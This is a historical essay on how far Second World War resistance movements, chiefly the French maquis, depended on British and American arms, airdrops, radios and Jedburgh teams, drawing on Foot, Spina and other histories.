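# How far wartime resistance movements depended on British and American arms, money and radios

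## What SOE and OSS were and how they supplied resistance movements

Resistance movements in the Second World War were groups of civilians, escaped soldiers and local politicians who worked against an occupying power inside the territory it held. Germany conquered Poland in 1939. Between April and June 1940 it took Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and the north and west of France. It left the rest of France to a dependent government at Vichy until November 1942, when German troops moved in there too. In April 1941 Germany, Italy and their allies broke up Yugoslavia and occupied Greece, and from June the German army overran the western Soviet Union. Japan, which already held much of eastern China, seized Malaya, Burma, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies between December 1941 and May 1942. People in these countries could strike, print clandestine newspapers and hide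 fugitives without foreign help. Fighting was harder because the occupiers confiscated weapons. Anyone who wanted more had to steal, buy or make them, or find an outside sponsor, meaning a state beyond the occupier's control that supplies a resistance movement.

### The two services

Britain took on that role in the summer of 1940, largely because it had few other ways of hurting Germany. On 25 May, with France collapsing, the chiefs of staff told the War Cabinet that Germany might still lose through economic pressure, bombing and "widespread revolt in her conquered territories". That argument led the government to create the Special Operations Executive (SOE), a secret service for sabotage and aid to resistance, in July. It combined three small offices that had been studying propaganda, sabotage and guerrilla warfare since 1938, and put the new service under Hugh Dalton, the Minister of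 Economic Warfare. Dalton wanted movements like Sinn Fein in Ireland or the Chinese guerrillas then fighting Japan, and thought neither the civil service nor the army could run them. By the end of September, however, the War Cabinet had demoted subversion to "a strictly supplementary course of action".

*SOE in France* (Foot, 1966), the British official history, describes SOE's work as finding outbreaks of national anger, encouraging the feeble ones, arming them as they grew, and coaxing the strong ones to act where the Allies would gain most. A movement might need only some of this help. A sponsor can start a movement where nobody has organised one, enlarge one that local people began by arming those who would otherwise have waited, or keep one alive through a hungry winter or a German sweep. It can also make a movement effective, usually with explosives, training and orders that tie an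 attack to a larger plan.

Claims about outside help often confuse whether a resistance movement could exist with how much it could achieve. Foot judged that without the arms that came through SOE, French resistance "could not have exerted a tenth of its actual effort". That is an estimate of effect, and a large movement could have existed without those arms. Foot also wrote of spontaneous outbursts against Nazi rule in every country that Germany occupied. His estimate reflects the supplier's view, since he worked mainly from London files and had almost no access to the archives in Paris.

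SOE ran its operations through country sections, whose staff knew the language of their territory and found, briefed and controlled the agents for it. French politics meant that France needed several sections. F Section kept apart from General Charles de Gaulle, RF Section worked with his Free French staff, and two smaller sections handled escape lines and the Polish minority in France. F Section set up almost a hundred circuits, which were networks usually centred on an organiser, a courier and a wireless operator. It did so with just over four hundred agents, a quarter of whom did not return. SOE as a whole peaked in mid-1944 at just under 10,000 men and some 3,200 women, about the strength of a weak army division, for work across most of the world.

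The United States created the Office of Strategic Services (OSS) in June 1942, under William Donovan, to gather intelligence and run special operations. That month SOE and OSS divided the world into regions where one or the other would lead. Sacquety writes in *Supplying the Resistance* that SOE kept the lead in western Europe and OSS worked there under its general supervision. The two services' special operations staffs in London had combined their headquarters by January 1944. From May the combined headquarters was called Special Force Headquarters, and it was in charge of resistance in France and the Low Countries.

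The Americans could add mostly material, as Colonel Charles Vanderblue, head of the OSS special operations branch in London, wrote in July 1943. Within weeks, Washington had told the branch to prepare to equip 100,000 resistance fighters. The planners expected to lose so much in the airdrops that they doubled the quantities, to nearly 104,000 sub-machine guns and 793,000 grenades.

### One delivery

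A supply drop began with a wireless message from an agent or a proposal from a country section. *Air Support for the Underground*, in the American official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, describes the next steps for the "Carpetbaggers", the American bomber group that flew these missions from England in 1944. The heads of special operations at OSS and SOE ranked the requests. Their staffs plotted each drop zone on a map and sent the list to Eighth Air Force headquarters for approval. The approved list then went to the bomber group, whose commander ruled out anything impracticable and picked the night's targets. Once the group and OSS had agreed on the list by telephone, the country section told its agents to stand by and listen to the BBC.

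London signalled drops through the BBC's foreign programmes, which carried sentences that meant nothing except to the people expecting them. Georges Bégué, an F Section wireless operator in France, had proposed the method in the summer of 1941. "Esculape n'aime pas le mouton" (Aesculapius does not like mutton) announced a drop that night on a field near Chaumont. Agents could also use the messages to show distrustful local people that they came from London. An agent would invite them to make up a sentence, and hearing it on the BBC gave them good evidence that the agent's claim was true.

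Packers had by then filled the containers, the metal cylinders in which arms were dropped by parachute. Sacquety gives one standard filling: five Sten sub-machine guns with 15 magazines and 1,500 rounds, five pistols with 250 rounds, 52 grenades and 18 pounds of explosives, weighing 281 pounds. A bomber's standard load was fifteen containers. If all of them held this mixture, one aircraft could supply 75 people with a Sten gun and 300 rounds each, which would not last through much fighting.

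A reception committee had to be waiting on the ground to mark the drop zone and carry the supplies away. The Maquis, armed bands living in the French countryside, usually sent twenty-five men for fifteen containers. In the drill Foot describes, the committee chose level, open ground roughly half a mile wide. Three people with torches lined up near its centre, so that their line pointed the way the wind was blowing. The leader held a fourth torch, positioned so that the lights looked like a reversed capital L from the air. When they heard engines, they pointed the torches at the sound, and the leader flashed an agreed letter in Morse.

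American crews circled over the spot, flashing the letter of the day, until they saw the right reply. Committees often had signal fires burning already, but if Germans were nearby they waited to light them until they had exchanged signals with the aircraft. The pilot then came down to 700 feet or less and slowed to about 130 miles an hour, not far above stalling speed. The dispatcher, the crewman in charge of the hatch in the floor, began the drop on a signal from the cockpit. Emptying the aircraft took several runs. If the pilot flew too high, the wind scattered the load, and if he flew too low, the containers could burst.

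Then the committee had to hide everything, including the parachutes, before the Germans came looking at daylight. A full container weighed over a tenth of a ton and took four men to carry. One model came apart into five cells that one person could carry individually. A Pole had invented it after considering what it would be like to move a man-sized object around enemy territory. Foot mentions an agent who claimed to have hidden seventeen containers in one night with only three helpers, but he seems to doubt the claim.

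About two-fifths of these night flights to France failed. The success rate rose from about 45 per cent in the early years to 65 per cent in the first nine months of 1944. The Carpetbaggers' overall rate was also 65 per cent, with 1,860 sorties completed out of 2,857 attempted. By Foot's account, mechanical defects caused under 5 per cent of the failures, bad navigation about a tenth, and weather between a quarter and a third. In the remaining half or more, the aircraft and the reception committee did not appear at the same time, normally for reasons beyond the committee's control. Its members had to cross the countryside after curfew, and some agents forged themselves a doctor's or gamekeeper's permit to do so.

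To deliver weapons, an air force needed a couple of dozen organised people on the right field on the right night, including someone in touch with London. It therefore could not create an armed movement just by dropping weapons into a country. Agents sometimes dropped "blind", with nobody to meet them, and could then start recruiting, but supplies were hardly ever dropped this way. When a sponsor started a movement, it sent people first and weapons later.

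### The wireless link and its dangers

Colin Gubbins, who took command of SOE in 1943, called its wireless sets in the field "the most valuable link in the whole of our chain of operations". The type most operators used in France weighed thirty pounds and fitted into a smallish suitcase. It produced 20 watts at best, needed seventy feet of aerial, and worked only on the frequencies of the crystals plugged into it. At an agreed hour the operator sent an enciphered message in Morse to a receiving station in southern England. Early ciphers relied on a phrase the agent had memorised, often a line of verse. Later ones used a pad of silk slips printed with random letters or figures, and the home station held the only duplicate. SOE took control of this traffic in June 1942. Before that, it had to go through the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), SOE's rival in Whitehall.

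The Germans could locate a radio operator even if they couldn't read the message. A direction-finding receiver shows the bearing from which a signal comes, and bearings taken from two or three places cross at the transmitter. This takes time, so the danger grew the longer an operator transmitted. In a large town, a detection van could arrive within half an hour of the start of a long transmission. The Germans also learned to cut off the electricity district by district and note when the signal stopped, which told them which district the operator was in. Operators could use batteries, post lookouts, or change their crystals and hiding places, but keeping transmissions short protected them best, and that depended on whoever wrote the messages.

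Foot reports that the Germans caught almost all the early operators, some of whom had spent several hours a day at the set. In the winter of 1943–44 Yolande Beekman of F Section was still transmitting from one hiding place, at the same hour on the same three days each week, according to a neighbour who survived. The Germans located her set and sent her to Dachau. In September 1943 a member of SOE's security staff had written that detection of wireless operators caused more casualties than infiltration by German agents. If so, the radio link that circuits used to obtain supplies was also what was most likely to lead the police to them.

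A captured radio could do more damage than one that went silent, because German signallers who had the operator's codes and timetable could impersonate the operator and ask London for more arms and agents. This deception was known as a radio game. To guard against it, SOE gave each operator a security check, an agreed quirk in their messages whose absence should warn headquarters of capture. The check might be a wrong seventh letter, or every twelfth letter replaced by the one before it in the alphabet. When the Germans found out about the checks, SOE gave each operator two, one to reveal under pressure and one to keep secret.

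The checks were less reliable than this suggests. Jamming, poor reception and unsteady Morse filled genuine messages with errors, and the decoders could not always tell which errors were deliberate. An operator who changed sides would hand over both checks. Above all, a warning was useful only if somebody in London took it seriously, and F Section's officers thought the system unreliable. SOE could also compare an operator's touch on the Morse key with a recording made before departure, but a skilled German could imitate it. In the Netherlands, half a dozen such Germans used fourteen SOE transmitters to send messages to England.

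### Moonlight, weather and the shortage of aircraft

In May 1941 an Air Ministry staff officer estimated that supplying 45,000 resistance fighters would take 2,000 sorties a year. The RAF had at most five aircraft in England for SOE's work at the time, so each would have had to fly more than once a night all year.

Aircrews navigated by matching the rivers and lakes below to their maps, so they needed moonlight. Supply drops to France normally took place only between the first and last quarters of the moon, about half of each month. Even then, cloud or ground mist could hide a drop zone in minutes. In the Balkans, weather was the largest single obstacle. It accounted for 661 of the roughly 1,280 sorties that one American transport group failed to complete between March and October 1944. Distance also limited flights, especially in summer, when the nights were short. SOE set up a base near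 Algiers after the Allies landed there in November 1942, partly because southern France was closer to the Algerian coast than to England.

A radio beacon called Eureka should have made the field easier to find, since a navigator could pick it up from 70 miles away in good conditions. But it weighed nearly a hundredweight, and no agent could explain it away at a checkpoint. Many of the sets disappeared. Even so, by July 1944 the Carpetbaggers were flying on twenty-eight nights of the month, some of them in weather that would ordinarily have grounded aircraft.

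The number of aircraft limited supplies more than anything else. The RAF gave the work to its Special Duties squadrons. 138 Squadron mainly dropped agents and stores, while 161 Squadron also landed in French fields to deliver and collect passengers. Together they had 27 operational aircraft in November 1942 and at least 36 by the spring of 1944. Bomber Command lost nothing by giving up the Lysanders, the small single-engined aircraft that made most of the landings, but it could have used the Halifaxes and Stirlings that dropped stores to bomb Germany. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Moon Squadrons* describes a "frosty reception" at the Air Ministry when the Foreign Office first asked for help in 1940, and the National Army Museum records that Bomber Command resented having to lend aircraft.

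Charles Portal, chief of the air staff from October 1940, used to tell a senior SOE officer that bombing was a certain investment and resistance "a gamble which may be a gold-mine or may be completely worthless". In July 1943 he made the case more carefully to the other chiefs of staff, arguing that guerrillas in the Balkans were already getting results and deserved more aircraft, even if this took something away from the bombing. He thought groups in western Europe would be useful only when they rose, that they could rise successfully only once, and that Germany would not be weak enough for this for another nine or twelve months.

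Portal's argument was somewhat circular, since groups without weapons were bound to look unproductive. A movement also could not absorb a year's arms in the week before an invasion. But he had a point about timing. Churchill and SOE had worried from the start that too much sabotage too early would bring savage reprisals.

SOE was short of parachutes as well as aircraft, so short in the summer of 1943 that it considered restricting drops. The aircraft shortage eased in 1944, when the RAF lent bombers and transports and the Carpetbaggers grew to more than forty B-24s. According to Libre Résistance's *SOE action in France*, SOE's French sections had arranged the delivery of more than 10,000 tons of arms and stores to France by that September. Even so, the Carpetbaggers completed 1,860 sorties between January 1944 and the end of the war in Europe, fewer than the staff officer of 1941 had thought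 necessary to supply 45,000 fighters for one year.

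## France: airdrops and the growth of the maquis, 1941–1944

Aircraft based in England delivered over three times as much to France as to Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Denmark combined, according to RAF records in Coldspur's *Bridgehead Revisited*, a study of SOE's work in early 1943. If foreign weapons created armed movements, France should be the clearest case in western Europe. The records for France also show how much arrived each quarter and roughly when the maquis formed and grew, so we can check which came first.

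### Deliveries by quarter

Foot's table of air supply covers successful flights to France from both England and the Mediterranean. He used a tally made on SOE's side just after the war, and he called it a rough guide because the surviving sets of figures all conflict. The container counts below come from the same tally but exclude the Mediterranean flights.

| Period | Successful sorties | Tons of stores | Containers dropped from England |
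|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 22 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 1942 | 93 | 23 | 201 |
| January–March 1943 | 22 | 20 | 170 |
| April–June 1943 | 167 | 149 | 1,361 |
| July–September 1943 | 329 | 278 | 2,566 |
| October–December 1943 | 107 | 139 | 1,202 |
| January–March 1944 | 759 | 938 | 6,715 |
| April–June 1944 | 1,969 | 2,689 | 16,339 |
| July–September 1944 | 4,030 | 6,248 | 45,355 |

Airdrops to France totalled 586 tons in 1943, 25 times the 1942 figure but less than 6 per cent of the final total of about 10,500 tons. Three-fifths of the final total arrived from July 1944 onwards, when the Allied armies were already ashore.

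The totals are probably sound. Foot's figure for flights from England is about 8,400 tons, within 1 per cent of the RAF's 8,455.

SOE had hoped to deliver much more, much sooner. In May 1941 Gubbins calculated that a French secret army of 70 battalions would need 7,875 containers and 1,968 sorties. Flights from England did not deliver that many containers until early 1944, and the number of successful sorties did not pass his figure until the second quarter of that year.

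### The winter of 1943–44

Deliveries halved in the last quarter of 1943. Foot blames the weather first, because November, December and January were all stormy. But SOE and the other secret services also had only 23 Halifaxes to supply the whole of northern and north-western Europe, and senior Allied staff officers had little confidence in irregular troops. The previous winter had been just as bad, but tens of thousands of men were not yet living in the hills, as they were by early 1944. Coldspur records that the RAF completed 22 of the 79 sorties it attempted to France between January and March 1943.

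In January 1944 the French Committee of National Liberation, de Gaulle's government in waiting at Algiers, asked the British chiefs of staff for a large increase in airdrops. SOE asked for more aircraft at the same time. Portal offered about sixty sorties a month by Stirlings from a transport group.

Three men then went over his head to Churchill. Emmanuel d'Astier, a Resistance leader, and Forest Yeo-Thomas, an RF Section officer who had worked in France, both spoke well and felt strongly. Michel Brault, a lawyer, was less well known but better informed. He ran the *service maquis*, a clandestine organisation that tried to get food, clothing and medicine to the larger maquis. He had visited dozens of them, while Yeo-Thomas had seen three or four.

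At a meeting Churchill held on 27 January, d'Astier said that resisters were killing two Germans for every man they lost, a claim Foot calls bold and unverifiable. D'Astier also promised that the arms would not inflame French political rivalries. Bomber Command's main effort stayed on Germany, but drops to the maquis were now the first of its secondary tasks, ahead of other SOE flights, attacks on secret-weapon sites and minelaying.

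RAF sorties from England rose from 101 in the last quarter of 1943 to 557 in the first quarter of 1944. Churchill's ruling seems to have contributed to the increase, but it does not explain all of it. The American Carpetbaggers had already flown their first mission on 4 January, flights from the Mediterranean rose from 6 to 150, and the weather improved in March.

Some attempts to speed up the airdrops went wrong. In February aircraft dropped 220 containers through cloud over Haute-Savoie, and the Germans collected more of them than usual.

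### Where the maquis came from

Most of the men in the hills had gone there to avoid forced labour. Germany needed foreign workers to replace the men sent to the front, and the Vichy government passed laws to supply them. The first, in September 1942, mainly affected factory workers. The second, on 16 February 1943, called up men aged roughly 20 to 23 for the *Service du Travail Obligatoire* (STO), or compulsory labour service.

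In *La Résistance face au Service du Travail Obligatoire*, Spina (2019) counts 165,000 departures for Germany in the six weeks after the second law. Thousands of other young men headed for the forests and mountains, especially in Haute-Savoie. By mid-March "maquis" had become an everyday word.

The Resistance had not planned this and, according to Spina, none of its members wanted it. The Free French preferred small teams of saboteurs, the Communists preferred to fight in the towns, and the Allies worried that early guerrilla attacks would bring more German troops into France before the landings. Theatrum Belli's *Maquis et maquisards La Résistance en armes 1942-1944*, a review of a book by Stéphane Simonnet, also calls the influx entirely unforeseen. According to Wieviorka's *The French Resistance* (2016), London refused to support the draft evaders because mass disobedience did not fit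 its doctrine, so the first maquis had to live off the land.

The maquis certainly formed without a supply of weapons. Jean Moulin, de Gaulle's delegate in France, tried to get the RAF to drop arms in Haute-Savoie on the night of 14 March 1943, but the operation could not go ahead in good conditions. Coldspur reproduces figures from the French war ministry's archives showing that SOE dropped 32 Stens across France that month and 2,353 in June, by which time the maquis already existed. Many of the spring deliveries went to SOE's northern circuits, and the Germans captured a good part of these weapons when they broke up the circuits later that year.

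This timing is strong evidence against the idea that arms produced the maquis. Spina says that without the STO there would have been no maquis. The men's ages are consistent with this. He reports that 60 per cent of those who joined the Vercors maquis between February 1943 and D-Day were of draft age, as were three-quarters of the fighters on the Glières plateau in March 1944.

But most draft evaders did not become guerrillas. By Spina's count, only 40,000 to 50,000 of the nearly 250,000 evaders joined a maquis, while about three-quarters hid on farms and a tenth hid at home. *The maquis*, from the French defence ministry's Chemins de mémoire, gives the share who joined only as "at least 10%" and puts the maquis at little more than 50,000 men by the spring of 1944.

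More might have come if the maquis had been able to take them. Favereau-Brozen, who ran the maquis service in the northern zone, thought at least a third of the evaders wanted to fight, or nearly 50,000 men in his zone alone, though his position gave him an obvious reason to estimate high. A camp needed food, clothes, money and leaders every day, long before it needed Bren guns, and the Resistance was short of all of them.

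The maquis lost between a quarter and a half of its men in the winter of 1943–44. Those who had come only to escape the draft were often the first to go home. Cold, hunger and German raids would be enough to explain the losses, even without the fall in deliveries. In Haute-Savoie alone the Germans burned as many as 500 farms in three months, according to an agent's report that Foot cites.

By then the draft also gave men much less reason to join, because forced departures had collapsed after the summer of 1943. Spina finds that the men who joined in spring 1944 did so more to fight in the coming battle of liberation than to avoid the STO. So the draft explains how the maquis began and who made up its core better than it explains its growth in 1944.

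Radio was one form of outside help that reached the evaders early on. The BBC's French service broadcast the slogan "Ne va pas en Allemagne" (don't go to Germany) almost 1,500 times in 1943. That March it made a legend of 5,000 evaders in Haute-Savoie, which Spina thinks encouraged others to break the law.

Claude Bourdet, a Resistance leader, recalled that young men arriving in the forests imagined a powerful organisation that would look after them, and soon asked for weapons. Some may therefore have gone there partly because they expected help.

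National memory can overstate or understate Britain's role. Foot wrote from the files of the supplier, Britain, but in France Britain's contribution was largely absent from memory for decades, according to research by Laure Humbert and Raphaële Balu described in *New research sheds light on Britain's forgotten role in the French Resistance* (Stafford, 2025). The British delivery figures and the French accounts nevertheless agree on the origin of the maquis.

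### How many men had weapons

Estimates of the maquis run from about 25,000 men in the summer of 1943 to 41,000 at the start of 1944. Even well-placed people disagreed about the numbers. In the autumn of 1943 Yeo-Thomas reported that Brault was in touch with 18,000 maquisards, while Brault himself claimed 32,000. If every ton delivered by the end of 1943 had gone to those 41,000 men, each would have received about 30 pounds of stores. In fact, much of the material had gone to other people or to the Germans.

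Foot gives a far larger figure for the number of people armed. By mid-May 1944, "at the most optimistic estimates", F Section had armed 75,000 and RF Section 50,000. German captures of arms in 1943 probably cut the total by about a third, to some 83,000. This figure can exceed the whole strength of the maquis because SOE also armed saboteurs and reserve groups who lived at home and waited for the invasion.

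Even men who had guns were often short of ammunition. Brault estimated that at the end of April barely 10,000 men in the maquis had enough to fight into a second day. The Sten made the shortage worse because it fired fast and was so inaccurate that hitting a man more than a few feet away might take a whole magazine.

On 13 June, a week after the landings, General Eisenhower's headquarters, SHAEF, received word that the maquis lacked only supplies. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* gives a conservative estimate of 16,000 armed maquisards, with another 31,800 waiting for arms and enough potential recruits to bring the total above 100,000. The armed and those waiting for arms total 47,800, close to the French estimate of 50,000 for the spring. Only one in three of them had a weapon, even though far more arms had arrived in the previous five months than in the three years before that.

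These figures fit the idea that the draft, and then the invasion, brought in recruits who received arms late. They also show where the supply of arms limited the maquis. According to a February report attributed to Colonel Dewavrin, de Gaulle's intelligence chief, groups of under a thousand might suddenly grow to more than 10,000 if they received weapons and an opportunity. The report came from a rival British secret service that wanted SOE's flights cut, and Dewavrin later pointed out that he had been in Algiers at the time. But it fairly described what happened in June, when the landings provided the opportunity and hundreds of thousands came forward.

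### What one aircraft could arm

SOE saved time at its packing station by using standard loads. Load A filled twelve containers with 6 Bren light machine guns, 36 rifles, 27 Stens and 5 pistols, a total of 74 firearms. Each Bren came with 1,000 rounds, each Sten with 300, each rifle with 150 and each pistol with 50. The containers also held 52 grenades, 18 pounds of plastic explosive, 156 field dressings and almost 10,000 spare rounds. If the aircraft could carry fifteen containers, the extra three held more explosives, ammunition and dressings, but no guns.

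As a rule of thumb, RF Section assumed that 10 per cent of a month's deliveries would soon be in enemy hands, another 10 per cent would disappear in transit, and current operations would use up 20 per cent at once, leaving 60 per cent available for later. For one Load A, that means about 7 firearms captured, 7 lost, 15 in immediate use and 44 in reserve.

Nobody knows how accurate the rule was, and RF's historian doubted that anyone ever would. Lord Selborne, the minister responsible for SOE, told Churchill in early 1944 that losses on the reception grounds were under 5 per cent. Both his figure and RF's could be right, because his covered only the reception grounds and the Germans also found arms in barns and cellars weeks after a drop.

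In June 1944, American planners expected 36 B-17 bombers to arm 1,000 to 1,200 men. Each B-17 carried about twelve containers, so the 36 could have brought 2,664 firearms if all had carried Load A. RF's rule would leave 1,598 of these in reserve, about a third more than the planners' upper figure, and the 20 per cent in immediate use would arm additional men.

Other loads probably explain most of the gap. Twelve containers of Load B held 9 rifles and 11 Stens, with far more spare ammunition. Load C had no guns, only ammunition, magazines and dressings. Load D had 8 Brens, 9 rifles and 4 bazookas (shoulder-fired anti-tank rocket launchers). If nine of the 36 aircraft had carried each load, they would have delivered 999 firearms and 36 bazookas. This total may be close to the planners' figure only by coincidence, but it shows that a flight could arm far fewer people when it also carried the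 supplies they needed to keep fighting.

The same arithmetic makes Foot's estimate of 125,000 people armed by mid-May somewhat doubtful. At Load A's ratio, arming that many people would have taken about 20,300 containers. Flights from England had dropped about 12,200 by the end of March and 28,600 by the end of June. The estimate can therefore be right only if nearly every container held guns and everyone with a pistol counted as armed.

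### The daylight drops

SHAEF's planners calculated that the Carpetbaggers could supply about 13,500 maquisards in south-central France. Supplying another 34,000 would take some 340 B-17 sorties a month. The planners hoped this would bring virtual control of southern France, fewer German troops in Normandy and a place for airborne forces to land. The Eighth Air Force offered 75 bombers on 15 June and between 180 and 300 three days later. It had to train the crews hastily in the Carpetbaggers' methods.

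It made four mass drops, all by day.

| Date in 1944 | B-17s that dropped | Containers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 176 | 2,077 |
| 14 July | 322 | 3,780 |
| 1 August | 192 | 2,281 |
| 9 September | 72 | 810 |

The Air Ministry had rejected daylight drops in February because the Allies did not yet control the air over France. By the summer they had nearly gained that control. On 14 July, more than 500 fighters escorted the bombers and met about fifteen German aircraft.

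At the planners' rate of men armed per bomber, the 762 bombers could have armed 21,000 to 25,000 men, two-thirds to four-fifths of those waiting for weapons in June. By the time the last bombers flew, the Allied armies had overrun many of the drop zones.

*The Army Air Forces in World War II* credits the weapons dropped on 14 July with enabling the French to take control of the Saône-et-Loire department by the end of the month. In Savoie, about 5,000 maquisards fought an equal number of Germans for eight days in January and dispersed when their supplies ran out. They regrouped in May, and 5,500 of them were still waiting for arms on 1 August, when B-17s dropped 463 containers. At Load A's ratio, that was about 2,850 firearms, or one for every two men.

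### Glières and the Vercors

Many regular French officers in London and Algiers wanted large maquis to seize and hold defensible country. Politicians liked the idea too, because the French would then have freed some of their own soil. High plateaus looked suitable, and they were also good places for large airdrops.

Some 460 men occupied the Glières plateau in Haute-Savoie from mid-January to late March 1944, including 56 Spanish Republicans who had fled Franco, according to *Vivr Libre du Mouris*, a post on the military history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island. On the night of 13 February the RAF dropped 54 containers, and the maquisards carried the weapons down mountain paths to other parts of the department. The plateau was useful for receiving and distributing weapons, but the defenders had no artillery or aircraft and had to disperse when German troops attacked with both in late March.

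The Vercors, south-west of Grenoble, was much larger, about thirty miles by twelve and bounded by cliffs. In the spring of 1944 it had 400 to 450 maquisards in sixteen camps, according to the Musée de la Résistance en ligne. An officer RF Section sent to inspect the area reported about 3,000, and said 500 of them already had light arms. He was probably counting local men who had agreed to turn out when called.

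He asked for heavy machine guns, mortars and anti-tank weapons, and said they already had enough Stens. Francis Cammaerts, F Section's organiser in the region, also asked for long-range and anti-tank weapons. The mission that flew in from Algiers at the end of June had orders to hand out more Stens, rifles and grenades, on the grounds that "true guerilla tactics do not require the employment of heavy weapons". It was also under orders to advise the local leaders to avoid open fighting.

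This was sound advice for guerrillas, but the Vercors was already committed to a different plan. A French general in Algiers had signed an order for the plateau's fighters to mobilise on D-Day, without saying whether he meant the landing in Normandy or the later one on the Mediterranean coast. By the end of June the plateau was free of Germans and hung with flags. On 11 July its commander, Colonel Huet, called up the last thousand reservists, which gave him 3,200 men.

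Three days later, according to Chemins de mémoire's *14 July 1944*, 72 B-17s dropped 862 containers near the village of Vassieux. The containers held Stens, ammunition and clothes, but none of the heavy weapons. If all of them had held Load A, they would have contained over 5,000 firearms, more than the plateau had men. German aircraft arrived as soon as the bombers left and attacked the field until dusk. Some containers burned or exploded, and the maquisards could not recover the rest until the following nights.

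About 10,000 German troops attacked with air support on 18 July. The defenders held the cliffs for several days. On the 21st, about twenty gliders landed more than 200 SS soldiers on the strip at Vassieux, which the maquis had been preparing for Allied transport aircraft. Huet used up his whole reserve trying to drive them out. On the 23rd he ordered the maquis to disperse, five days later than Foot thinks he should have. The Germans burned, tortured and killed across the plateau, and did not spare civilians.

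Mortars might have cleared the landing strip, but air-dropped weapons of any kind are much less likely to have enabled 3,200 men, most of them barely trained, to hold the plateau against three times their number. The Allies could have supported such a position only by sending an army. Without one, the safer course was to persuade the leaders not to hold ground at all, but London and Algiers were sending them contradictory instructions about whether to do so.

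### Ambushes and railway lines

The same light weapons worked well for delaying the enemy. In Corsica in the autumn of 1943, French soldiers trained by SOE had attacked in groups of three or four and then vanished. They did better than the local partisans, who gathered in large groups that the Germans could counter-attack.

Foot reprints an Allied officer's account of an ambush in the Creuse, in central France, in August 1944. The maquis had about six rifles and two Brens, and the officer and two companions joined them with a rifle and two carbines. They fired at a halted German column for less than five minutes and left. The officer guessed at 30 to 40 casualties, but he thought the delay mattered more. The column had been moving at about five miles an hour, stopping for every tree trunk, and it kept shelling the wood long after the attackers had gone. That same month, an American officer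 held prisoner by a German division retreating through the Alps watched it take three days to cover forty miles.

Railway sabotage needed even fewer guns. On the night of 5 June, SOE's circuits made 950 of their 1,050 planned cuts. Two circuits later claimed more than 800 cuts that month in the Indre department alone, on and around the main line from Toulouse to Paris. An SS armoured division needed that line to reach Normandy.

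Spina estimates that the maquis caused only 2 per cent of Germany's losses of men in France in 1944, and notes that it was strongest in thinly populated regions of little strategic value. Foot bases his case on delays to German reinforcements, arguing that commanders in Normandy could no longer count on them arriving on any given day. He credits this partly to SOE, partly to the Allied air forces and partly to French railwaymen who acted on their own initiative. He says the people who blocked the roads included thousands who had never heard of an SOE organiser and had no direct support from outside France.

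## Jedburgh teams and American Operational Groups in France

SOE had planned since 1942 to send soldiers as well as weapons to the French resistance once the Allies landed. Peter Wilkinson outlined a plan for small French-speaking teams, each dropping with arms for about forty men. The teams would hand out the weapons, start the local people fighting and arrange further drops by wireless. SOE named them Jedburghs, after a small town near the Anglo-Scottish border. OSS planned its own larger units, called Operational Groups, which could fight by themselves if they had to.

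### The two designs

A Jedburgh team consisted of a radio operator and two officers, usually one French and the other British or American. Lewis (1991), in *Jedburgh Team Operations in Support of the 12th Army Group, August 1944*, describes the teams as a reserve that could bring resistance groups leadership, training, supplies and a link to London. They were to work at least forty miles behind the German lines and attack communications only when London told them to.

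Of the first 55 American officers chosen for training in Britain, 35 qualified. From February 1944 the Jedburgh teams trained in demolition, ambushes, enemy weapons, Morse and French at Milton Hall, a country house near Peterborough. In his memoir *1944*, Kehoe (1998), the radio operator of team Frederick, recalls that the men chose their own teammates after trying out different partners on exercises. Kehoe, who was 21, joined a French lieutenant with years in the army and a British captain who had raided Norway with the commandos.

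The Operational Groups began with 34 men each. In June 1944 OSS halved them to two officers and fifteen men, because the aircraft could not carry more and a large unit would have been hard to use in France. *Office of the Strategic Services* (Shaver 1993), a thesis on six of the groups, lists their three tasks: to make surprise attacks, help resistance groups, and seize bridges or power stations before the retreating Germans could blow them up. Only about a tenth of the soldiers OSS interviewed volunteered. OSS organised the groups by language, but it sent many of its Norwegian speakers to France.

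The Operational Groups always wore uniform, and the Jedburghs usually did, partly so that resisters would accept them as Allied representatives. Uniforms gave them little protection, because Hitler had ordered his troops in 1942 to kill commandos. Kehoe saw notices in Brittany warning that the Germans would treat parachutists as spies. Civilian clothes did not protect them either. On 30 August 1944 German soldiers stopped a horse-drawn cart carrying the three men of team Augustus, found weapons, a radio and false papers, and shot them.

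In all, 93 Jedburgh teams and 22 Operational Group sections went to France, with fourteen of the sections coming from Algiers and eight from England. They took their orders from Special Force Headquarters in London. General Koenig, whom de Gaulle had appointed to command the French Forces of the Interior (FFI), the umbrella organisation for armed resistance, formally took over that August, but his British and American deputies continued to run operations as before. Each Allied army also had a special force detachment, which was supposed to let its commander use the resistance ahead of him. The detachments had no direct contact with the teams, so every question and answer had to pass through London.

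### Team Aubrey, east of Paris

Team Aubrey went to the Seine-et-Marne to give an SOE circuit called Spiritualist another radio, mainly for ordering arms. The team consisted of two British soldiers, Captain Godfrey Marchant and Sergeant Ivor Hooker, and a French officer, Captain Chaigneau. They jumped from a B-24 in civilian clothes in the early hours of 12 August, and two more B-24s followed with weapons, ammunition and equipment.

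Hooker caught mumps the next day and ran the radio from his sickbed. The first request Lewis records from the team was for permission to move. Major René Dumont-Guillemet, the circuit's leader, had found some 1,500 volunteers in the northern suburbs of Paris, and London agreed on 14 August that the two captains could work there. Marchant travelled round the suburbs with Spanish identity papers, teaching sabotage to small groups that included Paris policemen. Chaigneau kept the resistance groups in touch by motorcycle.

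If both supply aircraft carried SOE's standard Load A, they brought the team 148 firearms, about one for every ten volunteers in the suburbs. Lewis mentions no later drop to the team and does not say how many people it armed.

On 25 August Dumont-Guillemet ordered his people to rise. Within hours London told him to wait, but he and Marchant thought calling off the rising would only cause confusion. Two days later about twenty vehicles full of volunteers arrived from Paris to set an ambush on a sunken road. Only two of their Bren guns worked, and only the Jedburghs could fire the four PIATs (hand-held anti-tank weapons). German armour opened fire while the volunteers were still unloading.

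They held out for about eighty minutes. A shell killed Chaigneau, Marchant hid by a lake for eight hours, and Hooker crawled two kilometres along a muddy streambed. Marchant put the French dead at 86. On 29 August Hooker and Dumont-Guillemet woke to machine-gun fire and found an American column driving past their hiding place.

The team probably helped the Allies most with its reports. It located active German airfields north of Paris and confirmed on 19 August that the city's garrison was leaving. It needed a radio and local informants for this work, but hardly any weapons.

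### Operational Group Donald, in Brittany

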